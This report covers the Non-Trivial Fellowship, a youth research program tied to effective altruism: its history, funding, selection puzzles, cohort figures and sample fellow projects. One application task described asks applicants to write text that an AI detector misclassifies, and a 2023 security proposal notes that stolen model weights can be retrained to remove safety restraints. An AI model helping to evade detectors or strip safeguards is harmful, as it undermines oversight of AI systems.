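# The Non-Trivial Fellowship: an online research program for teenagers on global problems

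## What is the Non-Trivial Fellowship, and how has it changed since 2022?

The Non-Trivial Fellowship is a free, selective, eight-week online program in which students who have not yet started university carry out a research or policy project on a global problem, such as AI safety, pandemics or disease. To reach the Fellowship, students first take a four-week online course called the Research Foundations Program. Fellows, as Non-Trivial calls them, then work alone or in a team under a facilitator, a paid mentor who is often a university student, and present their projects at a closing event called Demo Day. Leaf, a nonprofit with its own online courses for teenagers, absorbed Non-Trivial's operations in 2026. Leaf and Non-Trivial report that the Fellowship accepted 137 students from 26 countries in the summer of 2026, and that 125 of them finished. Most of the published figures about the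 program come from the two organisations' own annual reports, job advertisements and appeals for money. The main exception is the grant amounts, which the funders publish.

The program grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to try to find the ways to do the most good. Some give to low-cost, well-tested health charities. Others work on existential risks, which could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, and often rank advanced AI and engineered pandemics among the most serious.

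### From a lesson site to a fellowship

Peter McIntyre, the founder, came from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives students and recent graduates free advice on careers that do good. According to his personal web page, *Peter McIntyre and Biscuits*, he spent most of five years there and set up its one-to-one advising and its job board. Partway through, he left to help start the operations of Alameda Research, a trading firm, and returned in 2018. He left 80,000 Hours for good in early 2021.

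McIntyre's first version of Non-Trivial was a website. He announced it on 12 July 2022, according to the *Non-Trivial* page on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. It offered teenagers free lessons of five to ten minutes, with quizzes. The first course, *How to (actually) change the world*, covered some of EA's basic ideas: expected value (weighing each possible outcome by its probability), how much good a donation can do, and why career choice matters. 80,000 Hours already wrote for university students and older people, and McIntyre wanted something shorter for people not yet at university.

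Early readers liked the idea but disagreed about the tone. A few doubted that bright teenagers over about fifteen would tolerate material so obviously aimed at their age group, and one found compulsory quizzes condescending. McIntyre replied that the quizzes were by far the most popular feature among the users he had interviewed. He did concede that the course had no community at launch. Learners took it alone, whereas some people who took EA's existing discussion courses considered the company of others one of the most valuable parts.

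The Fellowship gave participants company, and it soon replaced the lessons on Non-Trivial's website. Applications opened in December 2022. In January 2023, McIntyre's *Non-Trivial Fellowship* described an eight-week online program for people aged 14 to 20, who would each start a research, policy or entrepreneurial project. They needed no background in EA. Anyone could sign up for the lessons, while the Fellowship chose a small group, paid them a scholarship and expected a piece of work at the end.

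### The cohorts

| Cohort | Dates | Region | Fellows who finished |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Applications from December 2022; program during the school year | Announced both as worldwide and as EU/UK | 161 for the whole of 2023 |
| Summer 2023 | Summer, exact dates unclear | Unclear | Within the 2023 total |
| Autumn 2023 (unconfirmed) | 30 October to 22 December, as advertised | UK, as advertised | Unknown |
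| Summer 2024 | 8 July to 30 August | No limit advertised | 132 |
| Summer 2025 | Eight weeks | Worldwide | Unknown |
| Summer 2026 | June to August | 26 countries | 125 |

McIntyre's announcement caused the confusion over the first cohort's region. It invited students "all over the world" but then described the cohort as teenagers "in the EU/UK". At least one reader thought the program was limited to the EU and UK, and objected to the timing because universities there often require very high grades, which leaves applicants little time to spare during term. Every later cohort known to have run took place in summer.

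The evidence for a summer 2023 cohort is a comment by a former fellow under Non-Trivial's October 2023 job advertisement. The commenter said they had completed the program "over the summer" and won first prize with a team project on information security at AI companies. It is less clear whether an autumn cohort ran. TeenLife's *Non-Trivial* (2023) advertised one with an application deadline of 8 October and a start date of 30 October, but Non-Trivial did not mention an upcoming cohort in its job advertisement, published on 17 October. The dates of fellows' project write-ups on the EA Forum do not settle the question. Most were posted in September and October 2023, which fits a summer program. One from January 2024 matches the winning security project, and one from February 2024, on where to put refuge bunkers after a nuclear war, could belong to either season.

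In its review of 2024, Non-Trivial also gave two totals for the early period, 161 graduates for 2023 and 176 fellows "from 2022/2023". It did not explain the difference. Perhaps 176 people took part and 161 finished, which would make the completion rate 91%, the same as in 2026. Neither total is broken down by cohort.

Less information is available about 2025. Borderless' *Research Fellows Program*, a listing on a site for students seeking opportunities, described an eight-week summer program, open worldwide, that would draw its fellows from the Research Foundations Program. Leaf and Non-Trivial compared participants' ratings of the 2026 foundations course with those from 2025, so the course ran in 2025, but they didn't give the number of fellows that year. The 2026 Fellowship is much better documented. Non-Trivial's *Meet the next generation of high impact leaders and researchers* invited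 the public to Demo Days at the end of the Fellowship, on 11 to 13 August.

### Growth that did not come

In October 2023 Non-Trivial had a team of two and wanted the capacity to support 700 fellows a year by the end of 2024. It described this as a 3.5-fold increase, which implies it was then supporting 200 a year, somewhat above either of the totals it later gave for 2023. By May 2024, when it was advertising for a head of outreach, Non-Trivial (2024) hoped to double the number of strong applicants within a year and so support more than 1,000 teenagers. The team had by then grown to three, as Stefan Torges, who had co-led a research group called the Center on Long-Term Risk, had joined to run the Fellowship.

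That year, 132 fellows graduated. In its review, Non-Trivial said its target had been 350, already half the capacity it had hoped for, and that it had cancelled two of three planned cohorts to make more progress on hiring. It hired Torges and a head of outreach and communications, Mary Renaud, but still missed its hiring targets. It blamed this on overestimating its own capacity.

The cancellations explain only part of the shortfall, because the cohort that went ahead was also smaller than planned. In *Summer program for high schoolers* (2024), Non-Trivial had promised to accept 200 people, but it selected about 150 fellows, according to the review. It received more than 10,000 applications that year, so a lack of interest cannot have been the obstacle. Non-Trivial regretted not doing more to find top scorers on its application puzzle, a timed reasoning test. This suggests that it was short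 of the particular applicants it wanted and of staff to look after them.

Non-Trivial's description of its purpose changed over the same period. In job advertisements from October 2023 and May 2024, it wrote that it believed the world's most pressing problems were currently "existential risks like advanced AI". In July 2025, when Non-Trivial (2025) advertised for a new chief executive, it described its mission as a global community of young people solving pressing problems, without saying which ones. The wording of a job advertisement is weak evidence of what happens in a program, but Non-Trivial had also spent part of 2024 revising its materials so that participants would form their own views, especially of EA ideas. Its first goal for 2025 was for participants to feel empowered to choose the problem they researched.

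### Three levels

The other large change for 2025 was to split the program into three levels, each more selective than the one before. The lowest was the Research Foundations Program, a new name for the Finalist Program that 420 people completed in 2024. Borderless' *Research Foundations Program* described four weeks of worksheets, calls and online discussion in which participants examine their values, compare global problems and draw up a career plan. The eight-week Fellowship became the middle level. Above it, Non-Trivial planned a Research Scholars Program for a handful of students.

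The number of places depended on funding. With minimal funding, Non-Trivial expected 500 people in the foundations course, 50 fellows and 6 scholars. With more, it expected 800, 150 and 12. The fellowship would therefore lose the largest share of its places, two thirds, if Non-Trivial raised only the minimum.

It is uncertain whether the top level, Research Scholars, ever ran as planned. Borderless' *Research Scholars Program* listed twelve weeks of part-time research from 16 August to 1 November 2025, at ten or more hours a week, with one-to-one mentoring by a leading researcher. Applications had closed, so the plan reached at least that stage. For the next season, Leaf and Non-Trivial's *2026 impact opportunities for pre-college students* no longer mentioned the twelve weeks. It described Research Scholars as an "ongoing" level made up of scholarships and individual help with research,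 university and careers, which is closer to a prize with support attached than to a course. Leaf and Non-Trivial's report on 2026 gave results for the foundations course and the Fellowship but none for a scholars program.

In practice the program has two levels with a reward on top, and neither level has grown much. The foundations course had 420 finishers in 2024 and 417 in 2026. The Fellowship had 161 in 2023, 132 in 2024 and 125 in 2026. These numbers are a long way from 700, but they are steady for an organisation that changed its main funder, chief executive and legal home in between.

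### Who has paid for it

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was the main early funder. It advises Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, on where to give. In July 2022, the month the lesson site opened, it recommended a first grant of about $1,005,000 for general support. A grant of $315,894 for the Fellowship followed in May 2023, as Open Philanthropy's *Non-Trivial* (2023) records. That October it recommended a further £1,019,088 (about $1,264,691). It placed all three grants under building the community of people who work to reduce global catastrophic risks, so it was funding the teaching of teenagers as a way to produce future researchers and policy staff in that field.

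The Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, also supported Non-Trivial in 2022, a few months before FTX collapsed. The amount is unclear. According to the EA Forum's page, the Future Fund and Open Philanthropy gave $1 million between them, but according to some versions in the page's edit history, the Future Fund gave that sum alone. The joint figure looks wrong because Open Philanthropy's first grant alone was slightly more than $1 million.

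Good Ventures then announced in a public statement that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes", which together made up less than 5% of its yearly giving. It said that working across so many areas had stretched its leaders too thin, and that the decision was its own and not that of Open Philanthropy's staff. It did not name the areas in the statement, but Non-Trivial wrote in its December 2024 review that high-school programs were among them, and called the resulting funding gap unexpected. The review quotes Open Philanthropy's lead grantmaker for Non-Trivial as saying that the program met Open Philanthropy's bar for cost-effectiveness and that "I would like to see them get funded."

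Non-Trivial put its funding gap at about $360,000 for 2025 and about $1 million for 2026. Its operations already had funding for most of 2025, so the $360,000 would have paid for another 100 participants, returning the program to the previous year's size. The $1 million was the core cost of running the organisation in 2026, and without it there might have been no program.

Two commitments closed most of the funding gap during 2025. In April Good Ventures made a final grant of $916,374 over two years, which its *Non-Trivial* (2025) lists as an "exit grant". This brought the total from Open Philanthropy's four recommendations to about $3.5 million. By July a new funder, Carina Initiatives, had agreed to cover most of the budget through 2027, provided it had confidence in the successor to McIntyre, who was leaving to work on AI safety. The successor would manage an annual budget of £600,000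 and be expected to triple the organisation's impact in two years. McIntyre kept a seat on the board.

### The move into Leaf

The job went to Jonah Boucher, who already ran Leaf. Boucher has a master's degree in education from Harvard and taught mathematics and science for five years. Leaf runs five-week courses that connect school subjects to global problems, with titles such as *The Mathematics of Morality*. It charges tuition on a sliding scale, while Non-Trivial's programs are free by default. Leaf and Non-Trivial also shared a funder. In 2025 Leaf became an independent US nonprofit, with money from Carina to run its courses through the summer of 2026.

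Before the 2026 season, Leaf and Non-Trivial planned mostly separate cohorts and described formal integration as a possibility for the future. Students who did well in Leaf's winter courses could go on to Non-Trivial's foundations program, and 43 received a referral. By March, Leaf (2026) reported that the two organisations were increasingly sharing resources, with Boucher setting strategy for both. Later that year, the organisations announced that they had consolidated Non-Trivial's operations under Leaf's charitable status but kept the programs distinct. Non-Trivial had also worked under another charity in 2023 and 2024, when Effective Ventures was its fiscal sponsor, lending it legal status and handling its money.

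Boucher now leads both organisations full-time, and McIntyre is one of three advisers. Several long-serving facilitators have become staff. Carina is still the main funder, with support spanning several years, and parents' contributions to Leaf's courses provide a smaller share of the income. Together, the two organisations aim to reach 1,600 students in their flagship programs within a year. They graduated 809 in 2026, 684 of them from Leaf, and have not announced how many of the new places will be in the Fellowship.

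## Who can apply, and how are fellows chosen?

Anyone aged 14 to 20, from any country, can apply to Non-Trivial if they will not have started university when the Fellowship begins. There is no fee. Applicants do not need standardised test scores, according to *Applications Invited for the Non-Trivial Fellowship Program*, a notice on the grants site NGOBOX that uses Non-Trivial's own wording for the 2024 round.

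These rules have hardly changed since the first announcement in January 2023. The one exception is *Online incubator with mentorship*, an undated notice on an EA opportunities board, which gives the age range as 14 to 19. The 19 is probably a mistake, because the notice carries a warning that an AI system generated its text, and a listing updated in November 2026 gives the upper limit as 20.

The deadline for the 2027 round is uncertain. Two scholarship search sites give different dates, with Scholarships360 listing 4 January and Scholarships.com listing 21 January. Both pages contain old details. Scholarships360 updated its page on 5 November 2026 but still directs questions to McIntyre, who has handed over the running of Non-Trivial, and Scholarships.com advertises the $30,000 prize fund of earlier rounds. In their report on 2026, Leaf and Non-Trivial asked readers to share the application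 for the winter Research Foundations Program after 1 October but gave no closing date. For students with only the listings to go on, 4 January is the safer deadline.

### From application to Fellowship

In 2024, students applied directly to the Fellowship. *Non-trivial Fellowship Program 2024 ($15,000 grant award)* (Ogar, 2024) describes a two-stage process. Students first filled in an online form and took a problem-solving quiz. Non-Trivial reviewed applications as they arrived, so early applicants heard back sooner. Students who passed the first stage had a video interview about the world's most pressing problems, their career plans and projects they might try. They did not have to prepare for the interview.

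Non-Trivial judged these applicants on ambition to change the world, critical thinking and curiosity. Ambition meant the resolve to work on a problem over the long term, probably for decades. Curiosity meant the drive to find out how the world works and how one person could do the most good in it. Only critical thinking had its own tests, the quiz and some written tasks. Non-Trivial presumably assessed the other two in the interview. Ogar did not mention the Finalist Program, so it is unclear where it came in the sequence.

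Students now reach the Fellowship through the Research Foundations Program, which has a short application. Borderless lists an email address, about 25 minutes of brainteasers from philosophy and mathematics, and about 20 minutes of puzzles. It gives the same steps for the Fellowship, so students probably fill in one application for both. The list no longer includes an interview. Scholarships360 mentions an essay, but this may just be the written answers to the brainteasers.

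It is less clear how students are chosen from the course for the Fellowship. In its public invitation to the 2026 Demo Days, Non-Trivial wrote that it had selected the fellows "for their accomplishments, ambition, and altruism". Ambition was also on the 2024 list of criteria, but accomplishments and altruism were not. The 2026 description is one line in an event invitation, not a selection policy, and Non-Trivial did not explain how much weight it gave to students' work on the course.

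### The brainteasers

The best account of the brainteasers is *Non-Trivial Questions* (2025), in which a rejected applicant quotes or summarises three tasks from the 2025 application.

One task was to write a text of up to 140 characters that a human reviewer would recognise as human but an AI reviewer would classify as AI-generated. The applicant had a chatbot write a short poem that spelled "HUMAN" in Morse code, with each word that began with a vowel standing for a dot and each word that began with a consonant standing for a dash.

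Another was a game for five players. Each player submits a number, and their score is that number times a shared multiplier, which is 50 minus the sum of all five numbers. A large number therefore helps the player who submits it but lowers the multiplier for everyone. The applicant titled the task "Racing to the brink", and Non-Trivial described the subtraction in its instructions as representing possible harm from exploration.

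If all five players agree on the same number, the best choice is 5, which gives each of them 125. But a player who expects the others to choose 5 can do better by choosing 15, which earns that player 225 and cuts the others to 75 each. The only stable outcome is for everyone to submit 50/6, or about 8.3, because then nobody would gain by switching alone. Players who each look after their own score therefore end up with about 69 each, little more than half of what they could have had by cooperating.

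The applicant worked out the cooperative answer and first chose 5 to show altruism, then switched to 25 to show mathematical ability. Choosing 25 is the best reply if the other four numbers add up to zero on average, which is an odd assumption about people trying to score highly. If all five had chosen 25, each would have scored −1,875. It is unclear whether Non-Trivial marked the number, the reasoning or both.

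The last task was a version of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to sacrifice some lives to save others. It is set in 2045, when scientists can copy a human brain into a computer. A runaway trolley is heading for a human worker, and the applicant can divert it towards a data centre that houses some number of these copies. The copies have no back-ups, and the original people are dead. Applicants had to say whether any number of copies would be worth more than the worker and, if so, give the smallest such number. No answer is simply correct, so the task must have tested how people argue.

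### The application puzzle and its critics

The application puzzle is a more conventional test, with questions on words, probability and logic. A probability question might resemble this invented example. A bag contains two coins, one ordinary and one with heads on both sides. You take one out without looking and toss it, and it lands heads. What is the chance that the other side is also heads? The answer is two thirds, though many people say one half. Three heads could be facing up, all equally likely, and two of them are on the double-headed coin.

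The word questions drew the first criticism. When McIntyre announced the Fellowship on the EA Forum in January 2023, a commenter who had tried the puzzle objected that the synonym questions, and to a lesser extent the analogies, were "dramatically easier for native English speakers". This is hard to dispute, because picking the closest word to "blithe" depends on knowing the word, and a gifted 16-year-old in Warsaw is less likely to know it than one in Leeds. The student in Warsaw would be at much less of a disadvantage on the coin question.

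The commenter also disliked that the puzzle displayed a score at the end. They said applicants would speculate about the cut-off and try to raise their scores by any means available, and that those with low scores might feel inadequate after what the commenter called "essentially an IQ test". Nobody in the thread replied to either objection.

It is not clear whether Non-Trivial changed the puzzle in response. Its 2024 call for applicants mentioned sections on probability, brainteasers and game theory but not vocabulary, so it may have dropped or reduced the word questions. But in its review of that year, Non-Trivial still described the puzzles as "SAT-like", and half of the SAT, the American university entrance test, is verbal. Non-Trivial has not published a comparison of native and non-native speakers' scores, which would settle the matter directly. There is also no public information on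 whether applicants still see their results.

In 2026, Leaf and Non-Trivial excluded applicants for verified dishonesty for the first time. They did not describe the dishonesty or say how many people they excluded. Some cheating has probably gone undetected, because students take the puzzle online and by 2026 a chatbot could have answered most questions of this kind.

### How many get in

For the 2026 round, 3,823 students applied. Leaf and Non-Trivial accepted 532 of them (13.9%) into the Research Foundations Program, and 417 completed it. The Fellowship then accepted 137 students. If all of them came through that year's program, about a third of those who completed it became fellows, or about 3.6% of all applicants.

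That makes the Fellowship selective, but much less so than in its early years:

| Period | Applications | Fellows | Fellows as a share of applications |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2022 to October 2023 | Over 25,000 | 161 to 176 | At most 0.7% |
| 2024 | Over 10,000 | About 150 | At most 1.5% |
| 2026 | 3,823 | 137 | 3.6% |

The first period has a range because Non-Trivial has given two conflicting totals. Its 25,000 applications may include some for a cohort that never ran, which would make the true share a little higher.

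Applications fell by more than 60% between 2024 and 2026, while the number of fellows barely changed. Neither organisation has explained the fall, which seems to have begun before Non-Trivial joined Leaf. In December 2024 Non-Trivial reported having received over 35,000 applications since it started, and in July 2025 it reported over 40,000, which suggests roughly 5,000 applications in the 2025 season. Both totals are rounded down, so the real figure could be several thousand higher or lower.

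A smaller applicant pool can still include more strong applicants. In its 2024 review, Non-Trivial set a target of raising the number of top scorers on the application puzzle from 53 to 100. By July 2025, it reported having 3.5 times as many applicants in roughly the top 0.05% as a year earlier. If both figures refer to the same group, that would be about 185 people, well above the target. But Non-Trivial did not define "top scorer" in the review, so the figures may not be comparable.

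### Who the fellows are

In 2026, students accepted to the Research Foundations Program had a median score on the application puzzle just below the 99.9th percentile for adults, higher than in any earlier cohort. For comparison, students on Leaf's own winter 2026 courses averaged the 91st percentile on Leaf's puzzle tests.

The 99.9th percentile should not be taken too literally. It implies that about 260 of the 3,823 applicants scored as high as the top one in a thousand adults, whereas a random group of 3,823 adults would include about four such people. Olympiad contestants are not a random group, but placing a score so precisely would take a comparison sample of many thousands of adults, and Leaf and Non-Trivial did not give the size of theirs. Applicants also have more reason to concentrate, and perhaps to practise, than adults who take a test for research.

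Non-Trivial's other favourite comparison is with Harvard. In its job advertisements of October 2023 and May 2024, it wrote that fellows scored higher than the average Harvard undergraduate on its admissions tests, without saying whether any Harvard students had taken them. The 2024 review has firmer numbers, from the SAT, on which the maximum is 1600:

| Group | Average SAT score | Students reporting a score |
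| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 fellows | 1564 | 37 |
| 2024 fellows | 1558 | 61 |
| 2024 finalists | 1533 | 35 |
| Harvard, as given by Non-Trivial | 1550 | Not given |

The fellows in this table scored 14 and 8 points higher than Harvard students, differences of about one step each, since the SAT reports scores in steps of 10. Only about a third of the fellows reported a score, and people with good scores are usually more willing to share them. The table therefore suggests that the fellows who took the SAT did about as well on it as Harvard students, but not that fellows as a whole are stronger.

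The review also contains results from the AMC, a series of American mathematics competitions whose high scorers qualify for a harder exam called the AIME. Among fellows who reported AMC scores, 84% of 37 in 2024 and 86% of 7 in 2023 had qualified. These figures describe only a minority of fellows, those already keen enough on mathematics to enter the AMC. Non-Trivial says it aims to attract applications from "a globally representative group of exceptional young people", and two American tests are poor evidence of whether it does. The 2026 fellows came from 26 countries, which is more relevant, but Leaf and Non-Trivial did not report how many came from each.

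Non-Trivial has published figures on gender and ethnicity for the fellows it admitted in 2024, and described them as similar to those for 2023. Of these fellows, 46% gave their gender as female, non-binary or other, and 54% were male or preferred not to say. About 14% gave their ethnicity as Black, Hispanic, American Indian or Alaskan Native, or "other", and the rest were Asian or Pacific Islander, white, or did not want to answer. These groups are too broad to show how many fellows were women, or whether most were white or Asian. The 2026 report has no such breakdown, and neither report covers family income.

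### Where the applicants come from

Non-Trivial looks for much of its talent at competitions. By the end of 2024 it had partnerships with the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the International Science and Engineering Fair, the World Schools Debating Championships and the AMC. It had also advertised for a head of outreach to manage more than £100,000 in grants to such partners and perhaps try working with popular YouTubers. For example, Non-Trivial's *$500 Scholarship Opportunity* (2024) introduces the Fellowship as an IOI 2024 sponsor, promises applicants that they will meet olympiad medallists, and lists earlier fellows with the olympiads they had attended.

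This is an efficient way to find high scorers, since the competitions have already identified many of them. It probably also favours students whose schools enter competitions and coach for them, which fits poorly with an application that requires no test scores and is open worldwide.

Students can also get in through Leaf, which referred 43 students to the Research Foundations Program after its winter 2026 courses. Twenty of them had never applied to Non-Trivial. Non-Trivial had rejected the other 23 and accepted them only after they did well at Leaf. Those 23 are a small group, but they are the best available evidence that an application of about 45 minutes misses some students who prove good enough when someone watches them work for five weeks.

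## What do fellows do, receive and produce?

In the four-week Research Foundations Program, students fill in a worksheet each week as they compare global problems and plan a career. Borderless also lists research toolkits, introductory calls and discussion on Discord, a chat platform. Students who finish receive a certificate and a free book.

One project suggests that Non-Trivial teaches students to compare problems by EA's usual criteria, which are how much harm a problem does, how much difference extra work would make, and how few people already work on it. In *Location Modelling for Post-Nuclear Refuge Bunkers* (2024), two fellows defend their choice of topic under the headings "Impact", "Tractability" and "Neglect", and mention that 80,000 Hours ranks nuclear war among the three most pressing problems. They took part before the foundations course existed, but the method was probably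 already in the curriculum.

### Eight weeks on one project

The Fellowship itself has six stages, according to Borderless. Fellows find a project, study the problem in depth, refine their idea, build a proof of concept, improve it over several rounds and present it at Demo Day. Borderless does not specify how long each stage lasts within the eight weeks.

A fellow from the 2024 cohort described starting with lessons on rationality and effective altruism, then choosing biosecurity, the prevention of outbreaks from natural or man-made pathogens, partly because of Covid-19. While reading about laboratories, the fellow noticed that privately run ones seemed to be subject to few rules, so the project became a proposal to regulate them. A call with an outside expert helped refine the plan.

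A proof of concept is a small version that tests whether an idea can work. As a proof of concept, one 2023 fellow who was designing a psychological questionnaire tried it on friends and family, then reworded the confusing questions. The two fellows with the bunker model ran it on a sample grid of 100 squares.

Borderless doesn't say how many hours a week the Fellowship takes, though it gives a minimum of ten for the longer Research Scholars Program. The Fellowship now runs in the summer, when many fellows have no school, so some may well work more than ten. A student with a summer job may want to ask about the hours before accepting a place.

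### Facilitators, speakers and other fellows

Fellows can work alone or in a team, and a facilitator mentors them individually. In 2024 Non-Trivial advertised facilitators from Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford. The biosecurity fellow thanked two facilitators for help with writing the proposal and for encouragement to read deeply into the subject, and a third person for feedback. A member of the team that won in summer 2023 described the advice of McIntyre and the facilitators as especially valuable.

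This is general coaching, and a fellow with a technical project may need more. Months later, the pair with the bunker project and a member of the 2023 winning team both used the published versions of their projects to ask for mentors in their fields. Apparently the Fellowship had not given them a lasting contact who could fill that role. Non-Trivial designed the Research Scholars Program to provide one, but only for a handful of students.

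Non-Trivial asked fellows in 2024 how useful they found the parts of the program, and published three of the scores in its review of the year:

| Part of the program | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discord community | Not given | 8.1 |
| Question sessions with speakers | Not given | 8.1 |
| Worksheets | 6.8 | 7.8 |

Non-Trivial said the worksheets' score rose because it had rewritten three of them to help fellows choose better projects. That is plausible, but different people gave the two scores, and the 2024 fellows also rated the whole program more highly. The speakers were Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks; the philosopher Peter Singer; the development economist Rachel Glennerster; and the technology investor Matt Clifford.

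The chat server scored as well as these four, which supports the view of early readers of McIntyre's lesson site that company mattered. Fellows were also more confident in 2024 than in 2023 that they would stay in touch with friends from the program, with an average of 7.5 out of 10, up from 6.3. Non-Trivial gave no score for facilitators. It ranked the speaker sessions second among all parts of the Fellowship, so if the survey asked about facilitators, they scored lower than both the chat server and the speaker sessions. That would be a disappointing result for a program that presents individual mentoring as a main attraction.

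### The range of projects

Non-Trivial has invited research, policy and entrepreneurial projects, but most public examples are research. In its 2024 review, it listed a forecasting model for dengue fever, a system for detecting plant diseases, an analysis of walking patterns to help diagnose Alzheimer's disease, and a technology for removing sun-blocking particles from the upper atmosphere.

None of the seven projects in that list is about AI safety. The EA Forum's page on Non-Trivial links to six project write-ups from the 2023 program, and three of them concern AI risk. One of the three proposes "automated parliaments" as a remedy for misaligned language models, and another proposes a cautious way for an AI system to learn what its designers want. Neither list is a fair sample, because Non-Trivial chose the first for an appeal to donors, and fellows interested in AI risk are the most likely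 to post on an EA website. The mix of subjects in a whole cohort is therefore unknown.

Readers can judge the work from the write-ups. *Developing a Psychological Scale to Measure Scout Mindset* (2023), the questionnaire project, tries to measure what the writer Julia Galef calls "scout mindset", the habit of trying to see what is true instead of defending what one already believes. People who deceive themselves will also give inaccurate answers when asked directly about this habit, so the fellow wrote two tests. In the first, respondents said whether they agreed with statements such as "I stick to my personal identity no matter what". The second looked like a logic test. Each question had two nonsensical answers and two defensible ones, and the choice between the defensible ones was meant to show how a person thinks.

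The fellow gave both tests to Cambridge undergraduates and to a group of parents on Facebook. As the fellow expected, the students scored higher, by about 6 points out of 100 on the first test and 16 on the second. For the first test, the fellow's significance calculation treated the students' average as exact, when it was an estimate from 42 people. Correcting this weakens the result, but a gap this large would still be unlikely to arise by chance.

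A larger problem is that the gap may not reflect scout mindset, since Cambridge students would probably outscore a group of parents on almost any test that looks like a logic test. The fellow also concluded that the two tests correlated because the same group scored higher on both, which would happen half the time by chance. Checking for a correlation would require comparing each person's two scores. The fellow recognised other limits, including a sample of 102 responses when at least 400 would have been better, and suggested comparing the tests with established measures of open-mindedness.

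The bunker project is more mathematical. Its aim was to rank places where 100 to 150 people could survive a nuclear winter, the long period of cold that could follow if soot from burning cities blocked the sun. The two fellows scored each place from 0 to 1 on four factors: population density, earthquake risk, firmness of the soil and temperature. They then combined the scores:

suitability = b × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄)

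Each s is a factor's score and each w is that factor's weight. The fellows set the weights by comparing the factors in pairs. For example, they judged population density twice as important as earthquake risk. The term b is 0 within 13.2 kilometres of a likely target, where the heat from a 1.2-megaton bomb is still dangerous, and 1 everywhere else. A place that close to a target therefore scores zero, even if its soil is good.

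The model's main weakness is that all the other factors can offset one another. The temperature score peaks at 18°C and falls almost to zero by 0°C, but a freezing place can make up for this with high scores on other factors. Much of Antarctica, for example, would score very well for its lack of people. The fellows proposed a final common-sense check to remove inaccessible sites, which would catch this case but leaves the difficult judgement outside the model. Their trial on the sample grid showed that the calculation runs and produces a ranking. They took this as a sign that the model can identify suitable places, but showing that would have required real locations and an independent way of judging them.

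Both projects are good work for people who have not started university. Each has a clear question and a method that a reader can follow and criticise. They are far from publishable research, as one would expect after eight weeks.

### The 2023 proposal on AI security

The best-documented winner is a policy proposal on protecting AI companies from theft. Its three authors, who worked on it in summer 2023, won both the main prize and a separate contest, the AI Governance Grand Challenge, for a total of $17,000. They submitted a written proposal, a video and a list of security practices.

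The contest brief seems to have narrowed the choice of subject. *Setting a High Standard for Frontier Model Security* (2023) matches its idea to security items in two existing documents, Open Philanthropy's list of twelve possible US policies and a survey of experts about good practice at AI companies.

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models of its time, consists largely of its parameters, the numbers that a company sets by training it at great expense. A thief who copies them has the model and can cheaply retrain it to remove its safety restraints. The team judged that AI companies had strong security by the standards of the software industry, but not strong enough to stop a determined attacker with the resources of a state. It also worried about employees with legitimate access, accidental leaks and flaws in system design.

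Other industries already face attackers of this kind, so the team proposed borrowing their methods. One was two-party control, taken from nuclear security, under which nobody can carry out a sensitive action alone. The team also recommended regular vetting of staff and, as models became more powerful, air-gapping, or keeping computer systems physically disconnected from outside networks. To limit the cost, the rules would cover only the people and systems involved with frontier models. They would be reviewed twice a year.

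The plan had four steps:

| Deadline | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 2025 | A survey of AI companies' security, with a report recommending improvements |
| 2026 | At least three companies voluntarily adopt advanced practices and check their own compliance |
| 2027 | The whole industry commits to a set of practices |
| 2030 | The US government enforces security requirements |

The team chose this order because companies could start at once, while government enforcement would take longest. It thought enforcement would work best, however, because a government can impose penalties. The team acknowledged that under voluntary rules, a company can save money by neglecting security and use it to get ahead of more careful competitors. Voluntary adoption was therefore meant to make strict security seem normal before the law required it.

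The sequence is sensible, and the proposal is unusually specific about dates and which agencies might do what. Some of the details are weaker. The team suggested using a company's market value to estimate how valuable its model is, and so how likely the model is to be targeted. That works badly for Google or Amazon, which owed most of their value in 2023 to other businesses. The team also left open whether models in use should be air-gapped. For most companies, that would mean withdrawing the product, because a model with no outside connection cannot answer customers over the internet.

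In January 2024 a member of the team wrote that they had not carried out the survey, the first step of the plan, for lack of time and did not intend to in the coming year. The team had earlier estimated a 60% chance that its involvement would last less than two years. The Fellowship paid for a plan but did not require the winners to carry it out or fund them to do so.

Winning projects from later years are harder to trace. After the 2026 program, Leaf and Non-Trivial published the amount of prize money but did not describe the projects that won it.

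### Demo Day and the scoring

For the first cohort, McIntyre promised prizes to the projects that had made the most progress, showed the most promise and were the best presented. Presentation skill has little to do with the quality of research, though it matters a good deal in policy work.

By 2024, staff were scoring projects out of 10, with input from subject experts. They gave 18% of that year's projects more than 8. That would be about 24 projects if all 132 graduates had worked alone, but some fellows work in teams, so the real number was probably lower. Non-Trivial aimed for 30% in 2025 but has not said whether it met that target, and the two organisations gave no equivalent figure for 2026.

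Even a published result would be hard to interpret. The staff who set the 30% target also marked the projects, so they could reach it through better projects or more lenient marking. Non-Trivial had also just changed its prize rubric, the written criteria for marking. A fairer test would have the same outside experts score a mix of old and new projects without knowing the year of each.

The scoring has since become more open. About two weeks before the 2026 presentations, which took place over three days, Non-Trivial publicly asked for outside volunteers with subject expertise to help choose the winners. It also announced eight topic awards in addition to the main scholarships, each with its own sponsor. Four sponsors work on AI: METR, which tests what AI models can do; the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy; and BlueDot and MATS, which train people for the field. Two, Faunalytics and Animal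 Charity Evaluators, work on animal welfare. The others were the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub and 80,000 Hours. A project on dengue or plant disease could still win a main scholarship, but none of the topic awards obviously covered it.

### What fellows are paid

Payments to fellows have changed almost every year:

| Year | Paid to every fellow | Prizes and other funding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | $500 | Up to $30,000 in prizes for the first cohort |
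| 2024 | $500 | "Up to $15,000 in funding" |
| 2025 | $2,000 | Unclear |
| 2026 | Probably nothing | $42,000 in scholarships for winners, $21,000 in project grants, $7,000 in topic awards |

The 2024 wording is unclear about whether $15,000 was the maximum per fellow or per project. The 2025 figure comes from the EA Forum's page, which McIntyre edited that July. Borderless also lists $2,000 for the eight-week program.

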